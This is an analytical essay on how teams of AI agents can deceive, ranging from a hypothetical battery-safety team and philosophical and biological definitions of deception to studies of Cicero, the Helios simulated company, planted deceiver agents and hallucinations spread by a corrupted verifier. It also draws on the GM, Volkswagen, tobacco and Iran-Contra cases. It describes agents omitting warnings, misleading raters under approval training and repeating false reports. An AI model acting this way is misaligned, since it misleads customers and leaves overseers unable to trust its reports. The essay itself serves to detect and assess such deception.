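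*Better Lie!* goes further and argues that misleading is generally worse than lying. A liar relies on us only to accept what he asserts, while a misleader also needs us to draw the further conclusions we normally draw from cooperative speakers, and so exploits a greater trust.

Others defend the common view. *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* contrasts Saul's view with that of Seana Shiffrin, who holds that lying is distinctively wrong. Sam Berstler argues that liars, unlike misleaders, act unfairly toward everyone else who shares their language. Emanuel Viebahn replies that some lies don't involve this unfairness, and that fairness isn't the only moral difference between lying and misleading.

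Saul's position seems the most convincing for teams of agents. A customer who reaches 95% confidence after hearing five true results may charge the battery overnight, just as she would have after hearing a lie. She can't be expected to ask about tests she has never heard of. An inspector who has the right to question the team and read its logs is more like the lawyer, so it matters more whether the team's answer was false or only incomplete.

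There is still a practical reason to keep the two charges separate. An organization has more control over what it asserts than over what people infer, and some customers will draw conclusions that nobody could have foreseen. A charge of deliberately misleading people therefore needs evidence that someone expected the false conclusion and chose the reports to produce it. If an assessor has that evidence, the fact that each report was true is no reason to judge the organization less harshly.

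## Recognizing deception that no agent intended

A misleading statement can persist in a team of agents because it persuades customers to buy, even if no agent chose it for that reason. Suppose the designer of the battery team trains the summary agent on sales figures and keeps the versions whose pages sell the most batteries. Pages that omit the leaks sell better, so the agent learns to omit them. It has no plan to deceive anyone, and nobody told it to hide anything. Its page may match, word for word, the one that the original team produced by honest error. Whether the sales-trained page counts as deception depends on whether deception requires an intention.

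### Intention without a mind

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) summarizes the standard philosophical view that causing a false belief is deception only if it is done intentionally. If intentions require a mental life, an assessor would have to settle whether machines have one before judging whether any of their statements are deceptive.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by defining intention through choices. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action also been certain to bring about the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he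 would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate a definition of deception that builds on this idea. It applies to structural causal games, which are models of games that show which variables influence which others. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
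2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief is also defined by behaviour here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9, and the attacker, who cannot see the defender's strength, wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is to stand its ground if strong and to retreat if weak. Because the attacker attacks only defenders that retreat, a weak defender gets 2 points by standing its ground and 1 by retreating, so it stands its ground. If the attacker were certain to hold back, the weak defender would retreat and get 3 points. It therefore stands its ground to prevent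 the attack, and it deceives the attacker about its strength.

The definition does not refer to consciousness, so an assessor could apply it to an AI agent. But it may not cover the summary agent trained on sales. After training, that agent may write the same page whatever customers do, in which case guaranteeing sales would not change its choice. Its training did respond to sales, so any intention in this behavioural sense belongs to the agent and its training together.

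*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) drops the requirement of intention and calls an algorithm deceptive if its operation makes someone accept a false claim and the algorithm does not operate as though the claim were true. This definition seems too broad. A website would meet it if a typing error made the site display the wrong weight for a battery and nothing else on the site depended on that weight.

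### Signals that last because they mislead

Biologists need a concept of deception for animals that probably have no intentions about anyone's beliefs. Some female fireflies, for example, imitate the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. To cover such cases, the philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced intention with benefit. Fallis and Lewis's *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* describes his view that a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits as a result. The benefit distinguishes deception from accident because signals that benefit the sender are reinforced by natural selection or learning, and so persist. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, takes a similar approach to AI. Under its definition, a system deceives if its signals lead receivers to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system, whether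 or not it intended this.

Fallis and Lewis accept Skyrms's general idea but argue that his detailed definition is too broad. They discuss a game about an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability. Terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal, aquatic females send another, and the male then chooses where to mate. An amphibious female's signal truthfully indicates that she is terrestrial or amphibious, but it also raises the probability that she is terrestrial from 1/3 to 1/2. The male then chooses the beach, which gives her 10 points and him 8. If he had known her type, he would have chosen the water, which would have given her 2 points and him 10. Skyrms's definition therefore counts her true signal as deceptive.

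Yet both sexes do better with these signals than without any. Without them, a male's best choice is always the water, and males average 6.7 points and females 4. With the signals, males average 8.7 and females 10. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that functional theories such as Skyrms's can classify fully cooperative communication as deceptive because they evaluate each signal separately instead of the whole arrangement. *Deception as Mimicry* defends the functional approach by treating deception as a kind of mimicry.

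Suppose a summary agent reports "passed" both for batteries with no faults and for batteries with a scratched label. When a battery is scratched, the report makes readers too confident that it has no faults, but the agent and its readers may both be better off with a short report. An assessor should compare the whole reporting arrangement with the realistic alternatives before calling one line of it deceptive.

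### A test for functional deception

An assessor can apply the functional idea to any misleading statement by asking whether the system would have stopped producing the statement if it had not misled its audience.

For the original battery team, the answer is no, because neither sales nor ratings affected the spokesperson agent's answers. It would have said the same to customers who already knew about the leaks. For the sales-trained team, the answer is probably yes. If customers had known about the leaks, the pages that omitted them would have sold no more batteries than the others, and training would not have favoured those pages. The first team's page is an error, and the second team's is deceptive in the functional sense, although no agent intended to deceive. A definition that strictly requires intent would classify both as errors by the agents.

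The test covers the period of training or other selection, not just a single conversation. A trained agent may keep writing misleading pages for months after customers have stopped believing them, just as a firefly would keep flashing at males that had learned to stay away. The assessor also has to check that the false belief itself produced the benefit. Pages that omit the leaks are shorter, and customers may buy more simply because the page is short.

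*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes comparing a model's answers when a false answer would benefit it with its answers when a false answer would not. A simulated stock trader that has used inside information can keep its gains by denying it, but one that has not used any gets no similar advantage from a false confession. A model that favours the false answer only when it has something to hide is probably responding to the advantage. If it favours false answers in both situations, it may just be unreliable.

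Outputs alone can't show whether deception was intended. Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The system will trade and conceal the trade a quarter of the time, but nothing in it selects concealment for its effect. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found some deceptive-looking behaviour without a deceptive mechanism, but also evidence that what the recipient knew could change how strongly a model preferred a misleading answer. Shkolnikov warns that even in the latter case the strategy may have come from the model's training data or prompt, so the result doesn't show that the model devised the deception independently.

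### Publishing the highest of eight estimates

Suppose eight agents each estimate how many charging cycles a battery will last. Every estimate is sincere and unbiased, which means that it is right on average, and the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The system publishes the highest estimate. If μ is the true battery life, σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, and ε₁ to ε₈ are the agents' errors measured in standard deviations, the published figure is on average

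E[max(μ + σε₁, …, μ + σε₈)] = μ + σ · E[max(ε₁, …, ε₈)] ≈ μ + 1.42σ.

If the battery lasts 1,000 cycles and σ is 50, the company will publish 1,071 on average. The published figure is too high unless all eight agents underestimate, so the chance of an overstatement is 1 − (1/2)⁸, or 99.6%. Adding agents increases the average overstatement, from 0.56 standard deviations with two agents to 2.51 with a hundred.

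Agents that run on the same model will probably share some of their errors. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average overstatement falls to 1.42σ√(1 − ρ), because the highest estimate differs less from the others. At ρ = 0.75, the overstatement is half what it would be with uncorrelated errors. But when errors are correlated, averaging the estimates no longer removes much of the error.

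No agent in this team reports anything it believes is false. The bias comes from the rule that picks the published figure, and how to classify it depends on why the rule is there. If an engineer chose the rule because they assumed that the highest estimate came from the most careful test, that would be a statistical mistake, and it would remain in the code whether or not it misled anyone. But suppose the system tries publishing the average, the median and the highest estimate in turn, then keeps whichever sells the most batteries. The highest estimate wins because customers take it at face value. It would have had no advantage if they had discounted it properly, so the figure is functionally deceptive. If a manager chose the rule in order to mislead people, that would be deliberate selection.

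Customers might eventually learn the rule and subtract 1.42 standard deviations from every figure. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* raises this problem for the fireflies. Once males have learned that predators and mates send the same flash, the flash no longer moves their beliefs in the wrong direction. According to the essay, Fallis and Lewis are willing to conclude that such a signal is no longer deceptive. That seems right for a customer who knows the rule, but the practice can still do harm. A competitor that publishes an honest average would lose sales if customers subtracted the same amount from its figure, so it would have a reason to adopt the rule too. New customers who don't know to subtract anything would still get a false impression.

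### Training on approval

AI developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to make highly rated answers more likely. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) argues that, without constraints on their behaviour, models trained this way probably have an incentive to win approval by any available means, including manipulation.

A toy calculation shows how this could happen in the battery team. Suppose the spokesperson agent initially answers "Yes, it is safe" 10% of the time, and otherwise gives a careful answer that mentions the 45 °C limit. Raters who cannot see the test logs approve the unqualified answer 90% of the time and the careful one 70% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of the unqualified answer by the ratio of these approval rates, 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29. The unqualified answer's share then grows to 58% after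 ten rounds and 94% after twenty.

Now suppose the raters know about the leaks and approve the flat answer only 20% of the time. Its odds shrink by a factor of 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 per round, and its share falls below 1% after two rounds. The false answer spreads only when it misleads the raters, so it is functionally deceptive. Real training is far more complicated, but an assessor can try this comparison by having two groups of people rate the same answers, one with access to the logs and one without.

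Such an answer could also come from imitating training text. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes imitation of manipulative text on the internet as the simplest way that manipulation could arise in a language model. A model that calls batteries safe because its training text often did would probably say the same to someone who knew better, so its answer wouldn't meet the test for functional deception, even if it matched the approval-trained agent's answer word for word.

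### Cicero's promises

This problem arose with Meta's Cicero, a system that played the board game Diplomacy in 2022, before teams of AI agents were common. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so they can promise support and attack instead. One part of Cicero planned its moves, and a language model wrote messages that matched the plan. Cicero could accurately tell a player that it planned to help, then attack that player if the planner later found a better move.

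Critics, including Park and colleagues, called the result deception. Park and colleagues define AI deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Shkolnikov notes that this definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. The definition fits Cicero fairly well, because a player who trusts Cicero's promises will repeatedly form false expectations.

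The functional test is less conclusive. Cicero's language model learned to write messages from records of human games, and matched each message to the current plan. It might have made the same promises to players who ignored them. If so, a promise that the planner later dropped would be closer to a change of plan than to a deceptive signal. It would be closer to a deceptive signal if the developers had kept the versions of Cicero that won most often, and those versions won because other players believed promises the planner was free to break.

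Cicero also shows that sincerity at the moment of speaking does little to prevent deception in a system with separate parts. If a battery team's spokesperson agent promises a refund under the current policy and another agent then changes the policy, somebody has to check which promises are still outstanding.

### The lost cause at Helios

The most detailed example of drift in a simulated company comes from Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, an informal report by the writer Rohit Krishnan. He built a company, Helios Field Services, with five AI agents, one each to lead operations, finance, customer success, engineering, and risk and compliance. Each could see and change different parts of the company's systems, which included repair tickets, email, chat and billing records. The agents had to deal with an outage at an important customer, Clearwater Medical,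 while evidence about it arrived over several rounds.

The cause of the outage disappeared from the company's record in small steps. The finance agent mentioned "release timing" but left out the decision to hold back an approval. The engineering agent read this and wrote a timeline that omitted the hold. The operations agent relied on that timeline when it changed the repair order to "monitoring". By round 6, the record no longer contained the cause. The billing system showed that the clock measuring the outage against the service contract had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger a customer credit and a review.

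All five agents had received the decisive evidence in round 5, but they wrote five more reports without changing anything. When Krishnan gave the same scenario to a single agent, its account did not drift. He concludes that the agents were individually aligned and that the failure came from combining them.

That conclusion goes too far. Replacing the team with one agent removes the narrow roles, the separate views of the evidence and the handoffs together, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the drift. It also can't show that all five agents were sincere. Krishnan reports that the agents set the company's records to values that contradicted their own written reasons. The truth was also available to every agent after round 5. An agent could have passed on an incomplete account in good faith before then, but for later accounts an assessor would have to find out whether the agent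 overlooked the new evidence or disregarded it.

Helios nevertheless looks more like an error than functional deception. The false record could have saved the company money by hiding the credit owed to Clearwater, but nothing in Krishnan's account suggests that the record persisted for that reason. He also found that pressure from the company's leadership made no apparent difference. The case would look more like functional deception if a company used such a team for a year and kept it because it paid out fewer credits.

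The experiment shows that this kind of drift can happen, but not how often. Krishnan doesn't give the number of runs, and he revised the scenarios until the effect appeared. In earlier versions, the agents were cautious when a scenario looked like a test of whether they would lie, and they kept to the truth when serious evidence was easy to see. Shared documents also prevented the drift, because the agents behaved like a group editing a single note. These failed attempts suggest that giving every agent access to one lasting account of the cause could help prevent drift. Krishnan suggests an agent whose job is to maintain the company's record. Testers can measure this drift by counting the caveats that remain after each handoff.

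### False reports that honest agents repeat

A team can also inherit a falsehood from an agent that has left. *When Truth Is Distributed*, published in August 2026, tested this with stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each knew part of a story and had to work out where the object ended up. In one story, a turnip's last move was from a green bottle to a green pantry. Hannah, the agent that the researchers could instruct to deceive the others, saw this move. She could claim, for example, that the turnip had later gone back to the bottle.

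Across three models, at least three of the four agents other than the potential deceiver found the right place in 72.5% of runs when every agent was honest, but in only 14.2% when there was one deceiver. A second witness still reported the last move truthfully, but the other agents accepted the false report much more often. In the last round, about 71% of their statements endorsed the deceiver's conclusion and 25% endorsed the honest witness's.

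In a further test with GPT-5.5, the deceiver submitted its false report and left before the discussion. The other four agents had enough evidence to find the truth on their own. When the deceiver left only an empty placeholder, a majority of them reached the correct conclusion in 93 of 120 runs. The false report reduced that rate by almost 47 percentage points. In the final round, 273 honest agents across the runs still cited the report, and 197 of them accepted its conclusion.

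The functional test must count a statement as deceptive only if misleading people outside the team helped to keep it in circulation. Otherwise these honest agents would count as deceivers, because they would have stopped repeating the report if it had not misled them. But they were its victims and gained nothing from spreading it. Most rumours that circulate only within a team will not count as deception under this test.

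Whether the false conclusion is the result of deception or error depends on how the report originated. Here the first agent lied on instruction, so its deception continued through agents that reported sincerely. If that agent had misread its evidence instead, the later messages could look the same, but the conclusion would be an error. An assessor therefore has to trace a claim back to the first agent that reported it and the evidence that agent had. Agreement among four agents adds little support if they all relied on the same report.

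Adding fresh observers gave only partial protection. In another version of the experiment, three extra agents with no evidence of their own joined the discussion. They reduced the number of majorities for the false location by 90%, but the groups did not find the truth more often. The observers mostly made groups uncertain instead of wrongly certain, which may still be valuable when the alternative is giving a customer a false assurance.

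False claims can spread even if their first author didn't mean to mislead anyone. A language model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) studied how such claims spread among six agents that read one another's answers over five rounds. In the paper's model, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the source is confident, the two agents' answers are similar, and the source is influential in the network. The factors don't include whether the claim is true or whether anyone benefits from misleading an audience, so a hallucination can spread through the team without being deceptive.

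In Jamshidi's runs without an attack, fewer than 1% of claims were hallucinated and that share did not grow, so the results don't show that ordinary conversation between agents multiplies hallucinations. False claims multiplied when Jamshidi planted them through one agent, had two agents promote them together, or corrupted the verifier that checked them. Even without a defence, the team was slightly more accurate than a single agent, at 81.2% against 79.1%.

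The corrupted verifier did the most damage. The share of hallucinated claims rose from 8.9% in the first round to 16.4% in the fifth. Jamshidi also calculated a reproduction number. As with a disease, a value above 1 means that false claims sustain their own spread. It was 1.21 with the corrupted verifier. For runs without an attack, the paper gives 0.34 in one place and 0.04 in another, so the exact values deserve some caution, though both are well below 1. When a team repeats a false claim with growing confidence, an assessor should examine the verifier early, because its approval can make one agent's mistake look like an established fact.

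## Drawing on human companies with scattered knowledge

People who investigate human companies also have to find out whether a false statement came from ignorance, drift or deceit. Three cases that came before US authorities differ in who knew the truth. At General Motors, several departments each knew part of the truth about a dangerous ignition switch. At Volkswagen, engineers and their supervisors knew that diesel cars were cheating emissions tests, while many other people passed on the false claims. In the tobacco industry, senior executives knew about the dangers of smoking and agreed on what to tell the public.

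### General Motors' ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A bump from the driver's knee could move the key from "Run" to "Accessory", which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars only in February 2014, and by 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the airbags from working.

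GM's board hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He summarized his findings for the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). GM admitted further facts in a settlement with prosecutors, which is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). The table combines the two accounts and adds a detail from MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) about a state trooper's report.

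| When | Who | What they knew | What went missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2001 | Certain employees | Turning the switch off disables the airbags | The engineers who later studied the stalls did not have this in mind |
| 2002 | The engineer in charge of the switch | It turned more easily than GM's own specification allowed | He approved it, and investigators did not learn this until 2013 |
| 2004–05 | Engineers handling complaints | A bumped key could stall a moving car | They did not realize that the airbags would fail too |
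| 2006 | The switch engineer and some colleagues | New cars had a stiffer switch | He kept the old part number, so investigators could not tell why newer cars did better |
| 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper | The switch had probably disabled the airbags in a fatal crash | GM had his report on file, but no engineer investigating the switch reported seeing it until 2014 |
| 2007–11 | An airbag engineer, later also lawyers | In many crashes without airbags, the switch was not in "Run" | They had not traced this to the weak switch |
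| Spring 2012 | An electrical engineer, then supervisors and lawyers | The weak switch was the probable cause | They did not tell the regulator until 2014 |

Until 2012, GM resembled the original battery team because its files contained the facts but nobody had put them together. That year, its engineers noticed at a salvage yard how easily a Cobalt's key turned, and they measured the force with a scale for weighing fish from a bait shop. One of them searched the company's records, found the old complaints, and told his boss the next day that the switch was probably to blame.

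GM made the false statement in June 2005. After press reports about the problem, two safety executives drove a Cobalt and confirmed that a knee could switch the car off. One of them and a company lawyer then approved a press statement, which GM issued, acknowledging that this could happen "in rare cases". When the media asked further questions, GM replied that it did not believe this was a safety concern.

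GM was not fully open with its regulator even then. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) records that in February 2005 GM had warned dealers, but not car owners, about a possible "stall". One of the executives who had driven the Cobalt later kept that word out of an updated bulletin to avoid the regulator's notice. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not have found the bulletin, and only about 430 customers received the key insert it offered.

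The assurance was probably an honest error in 2005, because the people responsible for safety had decided that the stalls were not a safety problem. By the spring of 2012 it was no longer an honest error, because "certain supervisors and attorneys" knew the truth, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. Yet GM did not correct the assurance, and for about another year it certified that used cars with the switch met all safety standards.

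Theories of group belief differ on whether GM believed what it said in those certificates. On Hormio's account, the company's belief depends on what the staff responsible for safety believed, so GM certified something it disbelieved. On a joint acceptance account, GM could reply that its recall committee had never accepted that the switch was dangerous. Hormio's verdict is more convincing, because staff had kept the matter out of the formal recall process and GM's reply would let it benefit from its own delay.

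The date when GM stopped being merely mistaken is also open to dispute. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* accuses Valukas of accepting GM's argument that only the airbags made the defect dangerous, although more than 300 safety recalls had concerned stalling. In 2005, one manager had argued that losing power steering and brakes was a potential safety problem. In March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect by itself. From then on, GM's records contradicted its assurance about the switch, so that assurance fails Hormio's test of narrative coherence.

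Valukas concluded that a series of "individual and organizational failures" had delayed the recall. The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* reports that he blamed ignorance and dithering, not a deliberate cover-up, and that GM forced out 15 employees. His independence was limited because he chaired a law firm that acted for GM. In the 2015 settlement, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers, and it forfeited $900 million. JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015) reports that prosecutors would not charge any employees. Ignorance and dithering explain the years before 2012 much better than they explain the 20 months of silence that followed.

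### Volkswagen's defeat device

At Volkswagen, a group of engineers and supervisors knew the whole truth from the start. In 2006 they realized they could not build a diesel engine that would meet new US limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. According to the facts Volkswagen admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, they designed software that recognized the official emissions test. The cars passed the test, but on the road they sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount.

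Several engineers objected. One warned colleagues in May 2006 that they absolutely could not use the software in its current form in the US cars. That November, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. When engineers explained the software to two other supervisors in 2012, each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it.

Volkswagen falsely claimed that its cars met US emissions standards. It made this claim to regulators in applications from an office in Michigan, to customs officers on engine labels, and to buyers in advertising for "clean diesel". In 2014 Volkswagen updated the software to recognize tests more reliably. Employees told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars, and caused others to say the same. A dealer who repeated this may well have believed it, just as the spokesperson agent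 believed the page from the summary agent, which knew about the leaks.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* reports that Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017 and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. The company accepted that under US law it was responsible for what its employees had done within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The six supervisors in the plea agreement all ranked below the company's Management Board, so the company's guilt did not depend on what the board knew. The agreement protected no individual from prosecution. The agreement also shows that blaming "a couple of software engineers" was misleading, since one of the supervisors was in charge of engine development for the whole company.

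### The tobacco companies' denials

The US government sued Philip Morris and other cigarette makers in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler's 2006 judgment in *United States v. Philip Morris* sets out the history behind Lackey's example of directors with a cover story. In December 1953, the heads of several cigarette companies met at a New York hotel to plan a response to research linking smoking with cancer. Earlier that year, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds had written in an internal survey that clinical studies tended to confirm the link.

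The tobacco companies responded in January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they denied there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer and announced the committee that later promoted selected research. They also denied that nicotine was addictive. The chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson had written privately in 1963 that it was, but in 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they believed it was not.

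Kessler found that the companies had known the truth for decades and had deliberately denied it. She held Philip Morris and most of the other defendants liable for fraud, and no individual executive was a defendant. The collective knowledge doctrine allows a US court to treat a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know, though courts are much more reluctant to combine employees' intentions. The companies objected on appeal that Kessler had pooled different people's states of mind. The appeals court upheld the finding of fraud in 2009 without relying on pooling, because the evidence supported the conclusion that the executives responsible for the companies' statements knew those statements were false. Hormio considers it uncontroversial that the tobacco companies lied, and that seems right given these findings.

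### Claims about a company's own beliefs

In all three cases, companies made claims about their own beliefs. GM replied that it did not believe the stalls were a safety concern. Volkswagen's applications included a signed statement about pollution and public health that was declared to be true "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief". In the "Frank Statement", the companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health.

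An assessor can compare such a claim with records of what the responsible people thought. GM's claim was probably true when the company made it, even though the stalls were dangerous. The tobacco companies' claim misrepresented what their own researchers had told them. Volkswagen could not honestly cite what it knew about the engines, because its engineers had designed them to cheat.

Teams of AI agents can make similar claims. If the battery team's spokesperson agent had said, "We have no record of any leak", the heat agent's log would have shown that to be false. The assessor would not have to determine what the team believed about fast charging, but the statement would be a lie only if somebody had disbelieved it.

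### Similarities with teams of AI agents

Narrow roles caused much of the harm at GM. The engineers who handled the stalls debated whether a repair was worth its cost, while others investigated why airbags had failed. Employees also passed responsibility to one another. GM Authority (2014) quotes the Valukas report on the "GM salute", in which people crossed their arms and pointed at someone else. Agents can produce the same result without this habit. The battery team's heat agent left the leaks out of its report only because its task sheet went only up to 45 °C.

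Bad news also became milder or disappeared as it moved up through GM. Staff referred to an "anomaly" in the crashes, and top officials, including chief executive Mary Barra, knew few details about the switch, according to Insurance Journal (2014). Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* quotes Valukas's finding that staff had failed to raise significant issues with key decision-makers. In a team of agents, repeated summarizing can remove a warning even if nobody is afraid to deliver it. At the simulated company Helios, it erased the record of the decision that had caused an outage.

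Spokespeople at GM asked too few questions. The executives who drove the Cobalt confirmed that the engine would stop, but did not find out what else would stop working. In July 2012, a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the car. They replied that engineers were still looking for a solution, and the lawyer took this to mean that the legal department had done all it could. A spokesperson agent could make the same mistake if it asked whether anyone was handling the leaks and accepted "yes" as an answer. Its designer should make it ask both who is working on the problem and whether the battery is safe now.

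### Differences that help or hinder an assessor

Logged messages make deception easier to find. Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents, yet parts of the history had never been written down. World Socialist Web Site (2014) quotes his finding that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Agents usually communicate in text that the system stores, so an assessor can often see exactly what each agent had received before it spoke. But the assessor still has to know what to look for. The trooper's report sat in GM's files for seven years, and a search for the word "stall" did not find the bulletin about stalling.

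An assessor can also rerun agents to test whether they would have acted differently with more information. Nobody can do this with GM's engineers by returning them to 2005 and telling them about the airbags. For the battery team, the assessor can restore the spokesperson agent's context, add the two missing log entries and repeat the customer's question many times. If the agent now warns the customer, missing information probably explains the original answer. If it still calls the battery safe, the assessor should examine its instructions and training. The test works only if the operator has kept the same version of the model and its tools. An operator can also misuse reruns by repeating a question until an agent gives the answer the operator wants to publish.

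Copies of one model make deception harder to find because they can share a blind spot. In GM's case, a state trooper with no connection to the company linked the switch to the airbags five years before its own engineers did. If one model misses a connection like that, five copies of it may all miss it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Copies may also be less likely to disclose a deception. In August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would keep the software secret from California's regulator, but one employee told the regulator about the software anyway. Agents that share a model and a set of instructions might all have followed the script. Shared weaknesses can also help an assessor, because an error found in one copy suggests where to look in the others.

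Volkswagen and Audi employees destroyed documents partly to protect themselves from legal consequences. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, so it lacks one common reason to hide a mistake. Training that rewards approval could still teach it to hide mistakes, however, and an assessor can't offer an agent leniency in return for evidence or deter it from making a false statement by threatening punishment.

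Erased contexts are the greatest obstacle to finding out what an agent knew. Shortly before an order to preserve records took effect at Volkswagen, word spread that a company lawyer had recommended deleting documents, and about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of them. The company recovered many of the files, and investigators could still question people who had attended the meetings. If an operator deletes an agent's context and every log of it, no witness remembers what the agent knew. Operators may also delete contexts routinely to save storage, so a missing context is weaker evidence of guilt than a file destroyed just before an investigation. An assessor should therefore secure the contexts, the logs and the exact version of the model before telling the operator which statement is under investigation.

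## Telling contrived ignorance from ordinary compartments

The battery team's spokesperson agent never saw the leak results. Any organization that divides up its work keeps some information in one part and away from another. These compartments are usually innocent, but someone can also use them to have a speaker make a false statement without knowing it is false. Ignorance is contrived when someone arranges it so that knowledge can be denied later. The agents' messages may be identical whether the ignorance is contrived or innocent, so an assessor has to find out why the compartments exist.

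### Arranging not to know

*Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) opens with the example of criminal defence lawyers, who rarely ask a client whether he committed the crime. To preserve deniability, they ask what evidence he thinks the police have, keep their questions narrow, and cut him off if he seems too eager to talk.

Luban distinguishes between shielding oneself from knowledge and the ignorance that results. Someone who later does wrong may truthfully say he didn't know. But he knew what he was doing when he shielded himself, so he may deserve blame for that even if his ignorance excuses the later act.

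Philosophers disagree about how much culpable ignorance excuses. Suppose a driver leaves her glasses at home and hits a pedestrian she would otherwise have seen. She is to blame for leaving the glasses, which Smith (1983) would call her "benighting act". On the conservative position that Smith describes, her ignorance is no excuse for hitting the pedestrian. On the moderate position it is a partial excuse, and on the liberal position a full one.

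This dispute matters less when one party arranges the ignorance and another acts on it. If an engineer narrows a task sheet so that a spokesperson agent won't learn about leaks, the agent has done nothing to keep itself ignorant. The dispute matters again when the assessor judges the manufacturer as a whole, because the manufacturer is responsible for both the task sheet and the agent's answer.

US courts accept "willful blindness" in place of knowledge in many kinds of cases, from fraud to patent infringement. Lawyers also call it "conscious avoidance", and judges explain it to juries in what is known as the "ostrich" instruction. Every version of the doctrine requires that the defendant suspected the incriminating fact (Simons, 2022), so someone who suspected nothing was not willfully blind. *Contrived ignorance* (Luban, 2009), a later version of Luban's essay, begins with two businessmen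 who used forged leases to obtain hundreds of millions of dollars in loans through an unsuspecting law firm. As long as the firm suspected nothing, it was a victim of the fraud and had not contrived its ignorance.

Ordinary people also distinguish between kinds of ignorance. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025), a review of psychological research, reports that people assign the most blame to those who knew, less to those who chose not to know, and the least to those who simply didn't know. In one experiment, participants read about a chief executive who launched a product without knowing it was harmful. If he had chosen not to find out, they thought it more likely that he would have launched it even if he had known. When the researchers specified what he would have done with the information, it mattered less whether his ignorance was deliberate.

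These findings describe how people assign blame, which may not be how they should. But some philosophers and legal theorists also hold that a willfully ignorant person is as culpable as a knowing one only if he would have done the same had he known. That is a reason to ask whether an operator who knew the facts would still have let a statement go out.

### Deniability in the Iran-Contra affair

In the Iran-Contra affair of the mid-1980s, officials under US President Ronald Reagan secretly sold weapons to Iran and diverted some of the proceeds to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, approved the diversion. By his account, he discussed it only with Oliver North, a member of his staff, and deliberately did not tell the president. *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, an account of the case by the Independent Counsel, the prosecutor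 who investigated the affair, quotes the reason he gave Congress under oath in July 1987: "I wanted the President to have some deniability so that he would be protected."

Poindexter also testified that the president would have approved the diversion if asked, and that he would very likely have told Reagan about it if Reagan had raised it. He called his secrecy "compartmentation", a word that could equally describe an honest arrangement. In the Los Angeles Times' *Text of Hamilton View* (1987), Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House committee investigating the affair, objects that Poindexter had denied the president the opportunity to make perhaps the most fateful decision of his presidency.

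Luban's lawyers keep themselves ignorant, whereas Poindexter said he had kept his superior ignorant. AI teams will probably be closer to Poindexter's case, because other agents or people usually decide what information a spokesperson agent receives. The blame falls first on whoever withheld the information, but a superior can share it by encouraging the silence or neglecting to ask questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Members Scold Poindexter* reports that Hamilton told Poindexter, "If the President did not know what you did, he should have known." Hamilton also thought the missing information had led Reagan to make many false statements.

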